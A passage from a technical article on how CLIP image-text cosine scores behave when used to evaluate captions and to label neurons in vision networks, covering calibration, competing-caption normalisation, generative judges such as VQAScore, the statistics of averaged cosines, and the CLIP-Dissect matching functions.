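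CLIPScore does worse when a good caption isn't a literal description. For news photographs, it ranked pairs of captions in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the best reference-based metric. News captions often give a name or an occasion that nobody could work out from the picture. Hessel and colleagues also compared plain captions with ones written in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found the moody captions more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain ones a higher score 80% of the time. For ratings of the descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers, however, τ was 48.4, compared with 25 for text length alone.

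### Rank correlations and fixed thresholds

Even a perfect rank correlation with human ratings (τ = 1) doesn't show whether a cosine of 0.30 indicates an exact description or a loose association. Suppose people rate three captions 1, 2 and 4, and the cosines are 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30. Replacing the cosines with 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 leaves τ at 1 because the order is unchanged.

Engineers nevertheless use fixed cosine thresholds to accept or reject pairs. LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, includes only pairs with a CLIP cosine of at least 0.3. For the larger LAION-5B, the threshold was 0.28 for English texts and 0.26, with a multilingual model, for texts in other languages.

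Such a rule can discard many good pairs. People wrote each MS-COCO caption for its photograph, yet the average cosine of a matched pair is only about 0.30. Unless the cosines are distributed very unevenly around that average, a threshold of 0.3 would reject a large share of these pairs. It could also keep bad pairs, such as a picture of a printed slogan with a caption that only repeats the slogan. A filter with these errors can still improve a large collection, because it can raise the average quality just by removing more bad pairs than good ones. The errors matter more when someone uses the same threshold to decide whether one particular caption is true.

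### Calibration

One remedy is to translate each cosine into the average rating people would give. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested this on pairs of sentences with six text encoders. The encoders ranked the pairs similarly, and their rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.19 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

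For each encoder, Tacheny took 5,749 pairs with known ratings and fitted an increasing function $g$ that brings $g(\text{cosine})$ as close as possible to the rating. The simplest version is an S-shaped curve,

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}},$$

where the slope $a$ and offset $b$ are fitted to the data. Two more flexible functions gave nearly the same results. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between score and rating fell from as much as 0.36 to between 0.01 and 0.04. Among the pairs scoring at least 0.8, the proportion that people also rated at least 0.8 had ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders. After calibration, it ranged from 79% to 86%.

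The calibration didn't transfer to two datasets with different sentences and rating instructions. On both, the average gap between the calibrated scores and the ratings was between 0.06 and 0.14, and for three of the six encoders the calibrated scores were further from the ratings than the raw cosines were. Calibration still brought the encoders' scores closer to one another, because the errors were in the same direction for all of them.

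The method needs only a score and a set of ratings, so it would also work for images and texts, but CLIP would need its own curve, fitted to rated image-text pairs. The curve would have to be steep, because the average cosines of matched and unrelated pairs differ by only about 0.15. With invented values of $a=40$ and $b=-10$, cosines of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, so an error of 0.05 in a cosine of 0.25 would change the score by 0.38.

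A calibrated score also depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset used for fitting, because it estimates the average rating of all the pairs there with a given cosine. If many of those pairs are good matches, that average will be high. When a neuron-labelling method compares one picture with 20,000 words, nearly all of the words are wrong, so a cosine of 0.25 is much more likely to come from a wrong word than it was in the rated dataset. The calibrated score would then be too high.

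Calibration with a single increasing curve also can't correct a wrong ranking, because the caption with the higher cosine always gets a score at least as high. In the earlier heron example, the invented curve maps the generic caption's cosine of 0.23 to 0.31 and the right caption's 0.22 to 0.23, so the generic caption still scores higher. For the same reason, CLIP's scores on Winoground wouldn't change after calibration with a single strictly increasing curve. A separate curve for each caption could reverse the order, but fitting these curves would require human ratings for every caption.

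Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, attached an uncertainty to each CLIPScore. They repeatedly hid parts of the picture and words of the caption, recomputed the score each time, and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty. They then adjusted the spread on rated pairs so that it would be wider when the error was larger. This improved the correlation between spread and error in seven of eight comparisons, for example from 0.22 to 0.36 with the smaller of two CLIP models on the dataset used for the adjustment. However, they define error as the plain difference between CLIPScore and the human rating, so part of it reflects the different scales of the two numbers.

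Gomes and colleagues also used the hidden words to find mistakes in captions. If hiding a word raises the score, the word is probably wrong. They chose a threshold on one set of captions so that at most 20% of the words it flagged would be false alarms, and the rate on new captions was close to the target, at 20.2%. However, the smaller model located the wrong word in only 40% of the faulty captions. The main drawback for neuron labels is that the method works poorly on very short captions. A one-word caption has no other words to hide, so only the picture can be varied.

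### Normalising by competing captions

Instead of interpreting a caption's cosine on its own, one can compare it with the cosines of other captions for the same picture. The simplest version subtracts the average cosine of $K$ competing captions:

$$D=\hat v\cdot\hat t-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat v\cdot\hat t_k .$$

The subtraction cancels the baseline and the image-only term, but it cancels the text-only term only if the caption's value for that term equals the average of its competitors' values. The softmax that CLIP uses for classification is another version of this comparison.

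Unlike calibration, subtracting a picture's average cosine with competing captions can change which of two pictures scores as the better match for a caption. In an invented example, "a dog" has a cosine of 0.27 with picture A and 0.25 with picture B. The competing captions average 0.22 on A, which scores fairly high with every caption, and 0.17 on B. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B, so B is now the better match.

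The subtraction can't change the order of two captions for the same picture if both are compared with the same list, because it takes the same amount from each score. Comparisons like those in Pascal-50S therefore can't show whether it helps. Flickr8K-Expert and Composite could, because τ on those datasets also compares image-caption pairs with different pictures.

This takes little extra compute, because the competing captions need to be embedded only once. Choosing them is harder. If the captions are "dog", "puppy" and "hound" and their cosines are equal, a softmax gives each a probability of only one third, even if all three are true. If none of the captions is true, their probabilities still sum to 1. Comparing "a dog" with its natural competitor, "no dog", is unreliable because CLIP handles negation poorly.

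### Asking a generative model

A generative vision-language model takes a picture and a question and produces text. Unlike CLIP, it can process the picture and the caption together before answering. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) use such a model to compute a score called VQAScore in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. They ask the model whether the figure shows the caption, request a yes-or-no answer, and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score. To improve the results, they also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, which combines CLIP's image encoder with an 11-billion-parameter language model.

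| Test | Measure | Chance | CLIPScore | VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, generated pictures | matching pair scores above a non-matching one | 50 | 49.1 | 85.3 |
| COCO-T2I, generated pictures | same | 50 | 63.7 | 85.0 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated pictures | Kendall's τ with ratings from 1 to 5 | 0 | 14.5 | 38.0 |
| Flickr8K-CF, photographs | Kendall's τ with yes-or-no answers | 0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
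| Winoground, photographs | group score | 16.7 | 7.8 | 46.0 |

The gains are large on complicated descriptions and small on ordinary captions. Lin and colleagues worked with graphic designers to write GenAI-Bench's prompts, which test counting, comparison, negation and similar skills that CLIP is weak at. On Flickr8K-CF, τ rose by only 2 points, while the Pearson correlation rose from 46.5 to 65.4. Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, so a curved calibration can change it without changing τ. Calibration alone might therefore give CLIP part of that gain.

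VQAScore depends on some details of the question. Sixteen wordings gave Winoground group scores between 40.8% and 46.5% with the CLIP-FlanT5 model, but between 18.2% and 35.0% with the LLaVA-1.5 model. The choice of answer word mattered more. Asking CLIP-FlanT5 for "correct" or "wrong" and taking the probability of "Correct" lowered the group score from 46.0% to 18.0%. Using the probability also works much better than having the model write its answer, which gave 15.3%, because a written "yes" can't show which of two captions fits better.

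The probability of "Yes" needs calibration too. On GenAI-Bench's simpler prompts, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average VQAScore of 0.78, while people gave them an average of 3.1 on the scale from 1 to 5, just over halfway up. For DALL-E 3, the averages were 0.90 and 4.3. VQAScore ranks the two generators in the same order as people did, but it rates the weaker one much higher than they did.

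*DEPICT* (2026) asks a model questions about the picture, asks the same questions with only the caption available, and scores how well the two sets of answers agree. It also reran VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and smaller model than CLIP-FlanT5. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.48 to 0.61 on RichHF-18K, but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 on TIFA160.

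Generative judges are also unreliable for pictures that require factual knowledge. *KnowVis* (2026) tested image generators on prompts about science and human civilisation and had people check whether the pictures were correct. VQAScore's rank correlation with those checks was 0.25 for natural science, 0.19 for human civilisation and 0.04 for formal science. CLIPScore's correlation for formal science was negative. Scores based on questions tailored to the knowledge in each prompt agreed better with the human checks in all three fields.

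### The case for keeping the cosine

The cosine's main advantage is speed. CLIP embeds each picture and each text once, and every further comparison is a single dot product. Comparing 10,000 probe images with 20,000 words takes 30,000 embeddings and 200 million dot products. At the speed reported by Hessel and colleagues, about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, the embeddings would take a few minutes. VQAScore would have to process 200 million picture-question pairs, which would take 23 days even at 100 per second.

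CLIP also accepts any word or phrase, so a researcher can extend the concept set without training anything. Generative models allow this too, but when they write out a score or an explanation, the researcher has to extract a number from the text. VQAScore avoids that step, but it requires the model's answer probabilities. Lin and colleagues couldn't use it with GPT-4 Vision because OpenAI's interface did not provide those probabilities.

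Replacing the cosine with another formula for the same embeddings doesn't seem to help. Xu and Leiva compared the cosine with three standard distances and with small neural networks trained to score image-text pairs, and the cosine gave the best retrieval results. The comparison is less decisive because some of the networks were trained to imitate the cosine, so they had little chance of beating it. Also, for embeddings of length 1, Euclidean distance ranks pairs exactly as the cosine does, since $\lVert\hat v-\hat t\rVert^2=2-2\,\hat v\cdot\hat t$, so any difference between those two must come from the lengths of the embeddings.

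The cosine's ranking is often good enough for simple object labels. Hessel and colleagues tested it on captions with one noun phrase replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. This agrees with CLIP's strong results on replaced objects in SugarCrepe and with the small gain from VQAScore on Flickr8K-CF.

The two kinds of score can also be combined. Selecting the 20 words with the highest cosine for each of the 10,000 images leaves only 200,000 questions for a generative model, which would take about half an hour at 100 per second. The generative model can improve the order of those 20 words, but it can't recover a correct label that isn't among them.

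## Theory: what an average of cosines measures

Interpretability researchers usually score a neuron's label by its average cosine with the neuron's top-activating images, and they often average again over neurons, clusters or layers. The average depends on both how well the label fits the images and how much the images resemble one another.

### The average vector and its length

Take $n$ images with embeddings $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_n$ of length 1, and average them entry by entry to get $\bar v$. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, splits such an average into a length and a direction:

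$$\bar v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat v_i=R\,u,\qquad R=\lVert\bar v\rVert,\quad \lVert u\rVert=1 .$$

Here $u$ is the average direction and $R$ is the mean resultant length. $R$ is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and 0 if they cancel out. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives the example of two arrows on a circle, at 0° and 90°. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which points at 45° and has length 0.71. For 24 hourly wind directions recorded at JFK Airport on one day in 2013, the average direction was 6.3° east of north, and $R$ was 0.94 because the wind hardly turned.

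Now take a text embedding $\hat t$ and average its cosines with the images. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat v_i\cdot\hat t=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat v_i\Big)\cdot\hat t=R\,(u\cdot\hat t).$$

The mean cosine is therefore the text's cosine with the average direction multiplied by $R$, which depends only on the images. In Kulkarni's example, a text at 45° points exactly along the average direction, but its mean cosine is only 0.71 because its cosine with each arrow is 0.71.

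Two large sets of images can have different mean cosines with the text "dog" even if the average direction of each set has a cosine of 0.30 with it. If $R$ is 0.9 for set A and 0.7 for set B, the mean cosines are 0.27 and 0.21. This difference of 0.06 comes entirely from the variety of the images, and it is large for CLIP, where matched and unrelated pairs differ by only about 0.15 on average. Set A might show one breed on a lawn, and set B many breeds indoors and outdoors. A neuron with set B as its top-activating images could then be the better dog detector, even though its label scores lower.

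An $R$ of 0.7 is low for CLIP, because even randomly chosen MS-COCO photographs have an $R$ of about 0.69, the square root of their average cosine of 0.47.

For a single neuron with a fixed set of images, $R$ is the same for every candidate label, so it can't change which label scores highest. It does matter when researchers compare scores across neurons or accept only labels above a common threshold.

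*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) proves a more general version for two sets of vectors. The mean cosine over all pairings equals the dot product of the two average vectors, so comparing a new text with a whole training set requires storing only one vector for that set. If researchers describe a concept with several captions and average over those too, the score is $R_v R_t$ times the cosine between the two average directions, where $R_t$ is the mean resultant length of the captions. Captions that differ a lot from one another therefore also lower the score.

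### Averaging the embeddings first

Researchers can also average the image embeddings first and then take the cosine with the text. This gives

$$\cos(\bar v,\hat t)=\frac{\bar v\cdot\hat t}{\lVert\bar v\rVert}=u\cdot\hat t ,$$

which is the mean cosine divided by $R$. Sets A and B now both score 0.30.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) represent each neuron by the average embedding of the images that activate it most strongly, cropped to the relevant part. They then compare this single vector with text embeddings. They say averaging smooths out noisy backgrounds, and found that 30 images were enough for the average to settle in their ImageNet experiments.

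*Word Embeddings* (2020) found that this order raises the cosines. It aligned two sets of word vectors and averaged the two versions of each word. The average of two unit vectors that aren't parallel has a length below 1, and dividing by that length makes the cosines between words larger. The cosines between the averaged vectors had less random variation but were systematically too high.

The mean cosine measures how well a label fits a typical image in the set, while averaging the image embeddings before taking the cosine measures how well it fits what the images have in common. Reporting $R$ with either score lets a reader calculate the other.

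Each image embedding can also be scaled to length 1 before averaging. Without this step, longer embeddings have more influence on the direction of the average. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 1) is about 18° from the horizontal axis, but scaling both vectors to length 1 first makes it 45°.

### The average cosine between images

$R$ also determines how similar the images are to one another on average. As the measure of anisotropy showed, the cosines over all $n^2$ pairings average $R^2$, so they add up to $n^2R^2$. In a small set, the $n$ pairings of an image with itself, each with a cosine of 1, make a noticeable difference. Subtracting them leaves $n^2R^2-n$, spread over $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different images. The mean pairwise cosine is therefore

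$$P=\frac{n^2R^2-n}{n(n-1)}=\frac{nR^2-1}{n-1}.$$

For large sets, $P$ is close to $R^2$, so it is about 0.81 for set A and 0.49 for set B. The formula also saves computation, since it uses one average vector instead of a table of all pairs.

The mean pairwise cosine and the mean image-text cosine both depend on the images only through $\bar v$, so two sets of equal size with the same average vector have the same scores, however differently their images are arranged around it. For a large set with a positive $P$, the mean image-text cosine is approximately $\sqrt P$ times the text's cosine with the average direction. Both scores therefore rise with $R$. The pairwise score doesn't involve a text, so a high value shows that the images are alike in some way, but not that any label describes them.

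Anything that all the embeddings share also raises $P$. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be by reanalysing an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million Reddit comments. The earlier study used the mean pairwise cosine to measure how alike people's comments were, and found that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberal users' comments changed far less.

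Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then to longer openings. With the original encoder, the mean pairwise cosine was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150. This increase is eight times the change reported for conservative users, although every length used the same comments by the same people. Longer comments lie closer to the direction that all the embeddings share, which raises $R$. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average pairwise cosine.

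One remedy is to subtract an average vector from the embeddings. To measure how alike one neuron's images are, it is better to subtract the average of the whole probe set than the average of that neuron's images. Subtracting the images' own average makes their new average vector zero, so $R=0$ in the formula. If the resulting vectors have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine is then $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.02 for 50 images, whatever the images show. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves this and points out that it invalidates evidence in an earlier report by the same researchers.

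Even subtracting the average doesn't remove every distortion. When Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding of all comments and rescaled the results to unit length, the mean pairwise cosine still varied with comment length, from 0.34 at 10 words to 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. They also found that the rescaling could reverse a real effect.

*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses $R$ to measure how alike a set of token embeddings is. Since $R^2=P+(1-P)/n$, a smaller set has a higher $R$ at the same $P$. Five embeddings at right angles to one another have a $P$ of 0 but an $R$ of 0.45. For random MS-COCO photographs in CLIP, $R$ is about 0.76 with five images and 0.69 with 50. If a text has a mean cosine of 0.21 in both cases, averaging the embeddings before taking the cosine gives 0.28 with five images and 0.30 with 50. Scores computed this way are therefore comparable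 only between neurons with the same number of images, while the expected mean cosine of randomly drawn images doesn't depend on their number.

### From images to neurons

Suppose a group contains $K$ neurons, and neuron $k$ has $n_k$ images and its own label. Write $m_k$ for the mean cosine between that label and those images. There are two ways to score the group:

$$\text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_k n_k m_k}{\sum_k n_k},\qquad \text{per-neuron}=\frac1K\sum_k m_k .$$

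The two averages agree when every neuron has the same number of images. They can differ when researchers include every image that activates a neuron above some threshold, because one neuron may then have thousands of images and another only a few. In the following invented example, each group contains a texture neuron and an object neuron.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| texture neuron | 900 images, mean 0.20 | 100 images, mean 0.19 |
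| object neuron | 100 images, mean 0.30 | 900 images, mean 0.28 |
| per-neuron average | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| pooled average | 0.210 | 0.271 |

Group A's labels score higher than the other group's for both kinds of neuron, and its per-neuron average is also higher. Its pooled average is lower because 90% of its images belong to the texture neuron, and texture labels score low in both groups. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

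A claim that one layer's neurons are easier to label than another's calls for the per-neuron average, which describes a randomly chosen neuron. The pooled average describes a randomly chosen image. Liu and Shu had a similar problem with people who post a lot, so in one version of their analysis they replaced each author's comments in a month with a single average vector. Their estimate of the difference between the two political groups fell from 8.9 to 3.7 standard deviations with one encoder and rose from 1.6 to 2.2 with another, so changing the weighting could raise or lower an estimate.

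Each neuron has its own images and label, so the per-neuron average is an average of the products $R_k\,(u_k\cdot\hat t_k)$. If every $R_k$ in a group is 0.80 and every label has a cosine of 0.30 with its neuron's average direction, the group scores 0.24. A group with values of 0.96 and 0.25 also scores 0.24. You can't tell from the score alone that the second group has more uniform images and labels that fit less well.

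### Neurons that share images

A standard error describes how much an average would vary from one sample to another. The usual formula divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt K$, which assumes that the $K$ values are independent. This assumption often fails for neurons. Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs in one ResNet-50, and many of these probably share some top-activating images.

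Suppose two neurons have the same label and 50 images each, of which 15 are shared. An unusually clear photograph of a dog among those 15 raises both neurons' means. If the scores of different images vary independently, the correlation between the two means equals the shared proportion, 0.3. When every pair among $K$ neurons has a correlation of $\rho$ and each mean has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the group average is

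$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}} .$$

For 100 neurons whose cosines have a pairwise correlation of $\rho=0.3$, the standard deviation of the average is $0.55\sigma$, compared with $0.10\sigma$ if they were independent. The 100 neurons provide about as much information as three independent ones. Neurons with different labels can also be correlated, because some images have higher cosines with nearly every text.

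Kulkarni warns of the same problem in the wind data, where each hour's direction probably resembles the previous hour's, and doesn't use the data for statistical inference. Liu and Shu simulated their own design with no change in comment length and no real effect. Even so, 10% to 15% of runs gave a result significant at the 5% level, because the method underestimated the uncertainty in a series of monthly values.

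### Subgroups that cancel

The statistics of directions grew out of a question about the magnetism of Icelandic lava flows. Mardia describes how geologists brought the question to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who published a method for directional data in 1953. Some flows were magnetised along the Earth's present field and others in the opposite direction, which suggested that the field had reversed. Averaging all the arrows together would have cancelled much of this pattern. Kulkarni points out that two tight clusters in opposite directions can have an $R$ near 0, just as widely scattered arrows can.

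CLIP's image embeddings don't cancel so completely, because they all share a large common component. But different arrangements can still have the same average. Suppose half of a neuron's images show cellphones and half show rulers. If two images of the same kind have a cosine of 0.8 and two of different kinds have 0.3, the mean pairwise cosine of a large set is 0.55. A set in which every pair has a cosine of 0.55 has the same mean. The label "cellphone" might have a cosine of 0.28 with each phone and 0.16 with each ruler, for a mean of 0.22. A vague label with a cosine of 0.22 for every image would have the same mean. Reporting the standard deviation would distinguish the two labels, since it is 0.06 for "cellphone" and 0 for the vague label.

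Dreyer and colleagues look for mixed neurons by sorting each neuron's images into two clusters and checking how far apart the clusters' average directions are. Averages over neurons need a similar check. If retraining a network raises the label scores of half its neurons by 0.04 and lowers those of the other half by 0.04, every neuron's score changes but the average stays the same.

### Noise shrinks and the baseline stays

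*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) models each embedding as a common vector plus random noise. Averaging $n$ embeddings leaves the common vector unchanged and divides the typical size of the noise by $\sqrt n$.

The mean image-text cosine behaves the same way. Suppose an unrelated text has an average cosine of 0.15 with CLIP's image embeddings, and the cosine varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.03. Over 50 independent images, the mean is still about 0.15, with a standard error of 0.004. The mean is more than 35 standard errors above zero even though the text is unrelated to the images. A test against zero therefore can't show that a text is related to the images, and adding images only makes the result look more convincing.

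Averaging the embeddings first makes the baseline grow. Mitra and Kumar's formula for the expected cosine between two average vectors, of $m$ and $n$ embeddings, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},$$

where $\rho$ now stands for the squared length of the noise divided by that of the common vector. For random photographs in CLIP, $\rho$ is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. The expected cosine is 0.47 between two single photographs, 0.90 between averages of ten and 0.96 between averages of 30. Two neurons whose average embeddings have a cosine of 0.96 may thus be no more alike than two random handfuls of photographs.

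Mitra and Kumar averaged over the tokens of a text in their experiments. In four language models for code, the ratio of the lengths of two programs explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages seemed to Python. In CLIP, length had almost no effect when they averaged over a caption's tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's lower anisotropy and a small $\rho$, but these explanations conflict, because a small $\rho$ means that the common vector dominates and anisotropy is high. They also compared the captions with a single image of random noise, so the CLIP test doesn't show that averages over many image embeddings are free of the problem.

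### Choosing the best of many labels

Labelling methods usually try every entry in a concept set and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because taking the maximum tends to select labels that scored well by chance. If the scores of $M$ unsuitable labels are independent and normally distributed with the same mean, the expected highest score depends on $M$ as follows.

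| Number of labels | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 |

Suppose that unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.15 with a neuron's images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across words. The best of 1,000 such words would score about 0.21, and the best of 20,000 about 0.23. A photograph and its own caption average 0.30, so the best of 20,000 unrelated words would score more than halfway from 0.15 to the average for a matching caption.

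Averaging over neurons doesn't remove this inflation, because the search raises every neuron's score. The highest of 20,000 independent scores also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation about 0.3 times as large. The best scores of a hundred meaningless neurons would therefore cluster around 0.23, and the average of those scores would have a standard error of less than 0.001.

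Real concept sets don't match these assumptions exactly. "Dog", "dogs" and "puppy" have similar scores, so 20,000 words give fewer than 20,000 independent chances at a high score, and the inflation is likely to be smaller. A distribution with more extreme values than the normal would make it larger. Using more images per neuron reduces the part of the inflation that comes from random sampling of images, but not the advantage of a word that scores high with all images.

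A large concept set still helps, because a search can only find labels that are on the list. When Oikarinen and Weng enlarged theirs from 3,000 words to 20,000, the average text-text cosine between the chosen labels and the correct class names rose from 0.75 to 0.79 with CLIP's text encoder and from 0.42 to 0.53 with mpnet. They graded the labels against class names that the search hadn't used, so this gain isn't an effect of the inflation, whereas we would expect the longer list alone to raise the winning score. Researchers can remove much of the inflation by choosing the label on half of a neuron's images and scoring it on the other half, though a word that scores high with all images keeps its advantage.

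### A worked control

Comparing a group of neurons with random groups can account for both the baseline and the label search. In an invented example, researchers suspect that 40 neurons in a layer of 2,048 are unusually easy to label. They label each neuron with whichever of 20,000 words has the highest cosine similarity to its top 50 images, and these highest cosines average 0.258 over the 40 neurons.

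They then draw 1,000 random groups of 40 neurons from the same layer. Every random group must go through the same label search, because comparing searched labels with random words would make any group look good. If each neuron gets its own label, the search can be run once for each of the 2,048 neurons and the results reused for every group. If the method chooses one label for a whole group, the search must be repeated for every random group.

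The random groups average 0.248, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between groups. The real group's score of 0.258 is therefore 0.010 above the average for random groups in this layer. Six of the 1,000 random groups score 0.258 or more. If we count the real group as one of the possible draws, the p-value is (6 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.007.

Random groups should also match the real one in anything else likely to affect the score, such as the number of images per neuron. In their reanalysis, for example, Liu and Shu replaced every Reddit comment with a random comment of similar length, reran the whole analysis, and repeated this fifty times. On average, the random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users. Comparing the groups without matching for length had made an effect of length look like a change in what people wrote.

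To get an interval for the group's average, the researchers draw 40 neurons from the group with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the average. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the neurons' means have a standard deviation of 0.030, the interval is roughly 0.249 to 0.267. Each neuron drawn keeps all its images. Drawing from the 2,000 images individually would treat them as independent. With a standard deviation of 0.04 between images, the interval would then shrink to about 0.256 to 0.260.

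Resampling neurons still understates the uncertainty if many of them share images. In that case, the researchers can resample whole clusters of overlapping neurons. Overlap also affects the comparison with random groups. If the researchers picked the 40 neurons because they respond to similar things, those neurons probably share more images than a random 40 do, so the average of such a group would vary more than the average of a random group. It would then be fairer to compare them with other sets of neurons that overlap equally.

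Finally, the researchers report the spread of the 40 scores. An average of 0.258 could mean that nearly all the neurons score a little above the layer's average of 0.248. It could also come from ten neurons that average 0.300 and thirty that average 0.244, in which case three quarters of the group would be slightly harder to label than a typical neuron in the layer.

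## Labelling one neuron from image-text scores

The simplest way to label a neuron is to choose the word whose embedding has the highest mean cosine similarity to the embeddings of the neuron's top-activating images. Published methods usually start from the same cosines but differ in how they select the images, weight them or correct the scores. Some of these differences can change a neuron's label, while others change only the label's score.

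### CLIP-Dissect step by step

In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng arrange the dot products of CLIP's image and text embeddings in a matrix $P$, with a row for each probe image and a column for each word. The entry $P_{im}$, for image $i$ and word $m$, is a cosine similarity if both embeddings have length 1. The matrix doesn't depend on the network under study, so researchers can compute it once and reuse it for every neuron.

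They then run the images through the network and collect the activations of neuron $k$ in a vector $q_k$, with one entry per image. Column $m$ of the matrix, $P_m$, also has one entry per image. A matching function scores how well each column fits $q_k$, and they label the neuron with the word whose column scores highest. Labelling all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN, which trains a model to caption a neuron's top-activating images.

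Oikarinen and Weng compare four matching functions.

**Cosine** is $\cos(q_k,P_m)$, the activation-concept cosine. It compares a neuron's activations with a concept's scores across the probe set. Its inputs include image-text cosines, but it is not their mean.

**Rank reorder** uses only the order of a concept's scores. Suppose a neuron's activations on three images are (5, 3, 1) and a concept's scores are (0.20, 0.31, 0.18). The concept ranks the second image highest, then the first, then the third. Assigning the largest activation to the highest-ranked image, the next largest to the next image, and so on gives (3, 5, 1). The matching score is minus the distance between this vector and the original one. A concept that ranks the images exactly as the neuron does gets 0, the best possible score. Swapping two images with very different activations lowers the score more than swapping two with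 similar ones.

**WPMI** (weighted pointwise mutual information) first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities with a softmax over the words:

$$p_{im}=\frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}} .$$

For the set $B_k$ of the neuron's top-activating images, the score is

$$\mathrm{WPMI}_k(m)=\sum_{i\in B_k}\ln p_{im}-\lambda\ln \bar p_m .$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that word $m$ fits all the images. The base rate $\bar p_m$ is the average of that probability over all the neurons in the layer, using each neuron's own top images. The weight of the base rate is $\lambda$.

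**SoftWPMI** replaces the fixed set $B_k$ with a degree of membership for each image. Membership is 0.998 for the highest-activating image, falls in equal steps to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all others.

### What the ablation compares

The test below uses ResNet-50's final layer, where each neuron's correct label is its class name. The concept set is the 1,000 class names, and top-1 accuracy is the percentage of neurons given exactly the right one. The last column uses the 20,000 common words as the concept set instead, and gives the average text-text cosine between label and class name, measured with mpnet. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Broden contains images with detailed annotations of objects, parts, textures and colours, but CLIP-Dissect doesn't use the annotations.

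| Function | Images used | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet + Broden | Average accuracy | Average mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | all | 8.50% | 5.70% | 15.90% | 11.40% | 10.38% | 0.258 |
| WPMI | top 28 | 23.80% | 47.10% | 87.00% | 86.90% | 61.20% | 0.448 |
| Rank reorder | top 5% | 36.30% | 57.50% | 89.80% | 89.90% | 68.38% | 0.426 |
| SoftWPMI | top 100 | 46.20% | 70.50% | 95.00% | 95.40% | 76.78% | 0.453 |

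SoftWPMI has the highest average on both measures, but the four functions differ in both their formulas and the images they use. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine does badly because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Running all four functions on the same images would test this.

The baseline cosine is probably another reason. Suppose two unrelated concepts each have scores that average 0.20 over the probe set, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their columns then have a cosine of 0.98, because both consist mostly of the same constant. The method has to pick the neuron's label from thousands of nearly parallel columns. Pearson correlation would remove the constant by subtracting each column's mean, but the ablation doesn't include it.

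The settings also somewhat favour the methods that scored best. Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's values of $a$, $\lambda$ and the number of images because they gave the best results on the final layer of ResNet-50, the layer used in the test. The cosine has no such settings. This tuning could affect the small differences between WPMI, rank reorder and SoftWPMI, but it could hardly explain a gap of 50 percentage points or more.

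### WPMI without its base rate

The cosine's poor result says nothing about the mean image-text cosine, which is closer to WPMI. To see how close, assume that all embeddings have length 1, so that every $P_{im}$ is an image-text cosine. Write $Z_i$ for the sum in the softmax, $\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln p_{im}=aP_{im}-\ln Z_i .$$

If $B_k$ contains $n$ images and $\bar c_{km}$ is the mean cosine of word $m$ with them, adding up the logarithms gives

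$$\sum_{i\in B_k}\ln p_{im}=a\,n\,\bar c_{km}-\sum_{i\in B_k}\ln Z_i .$$

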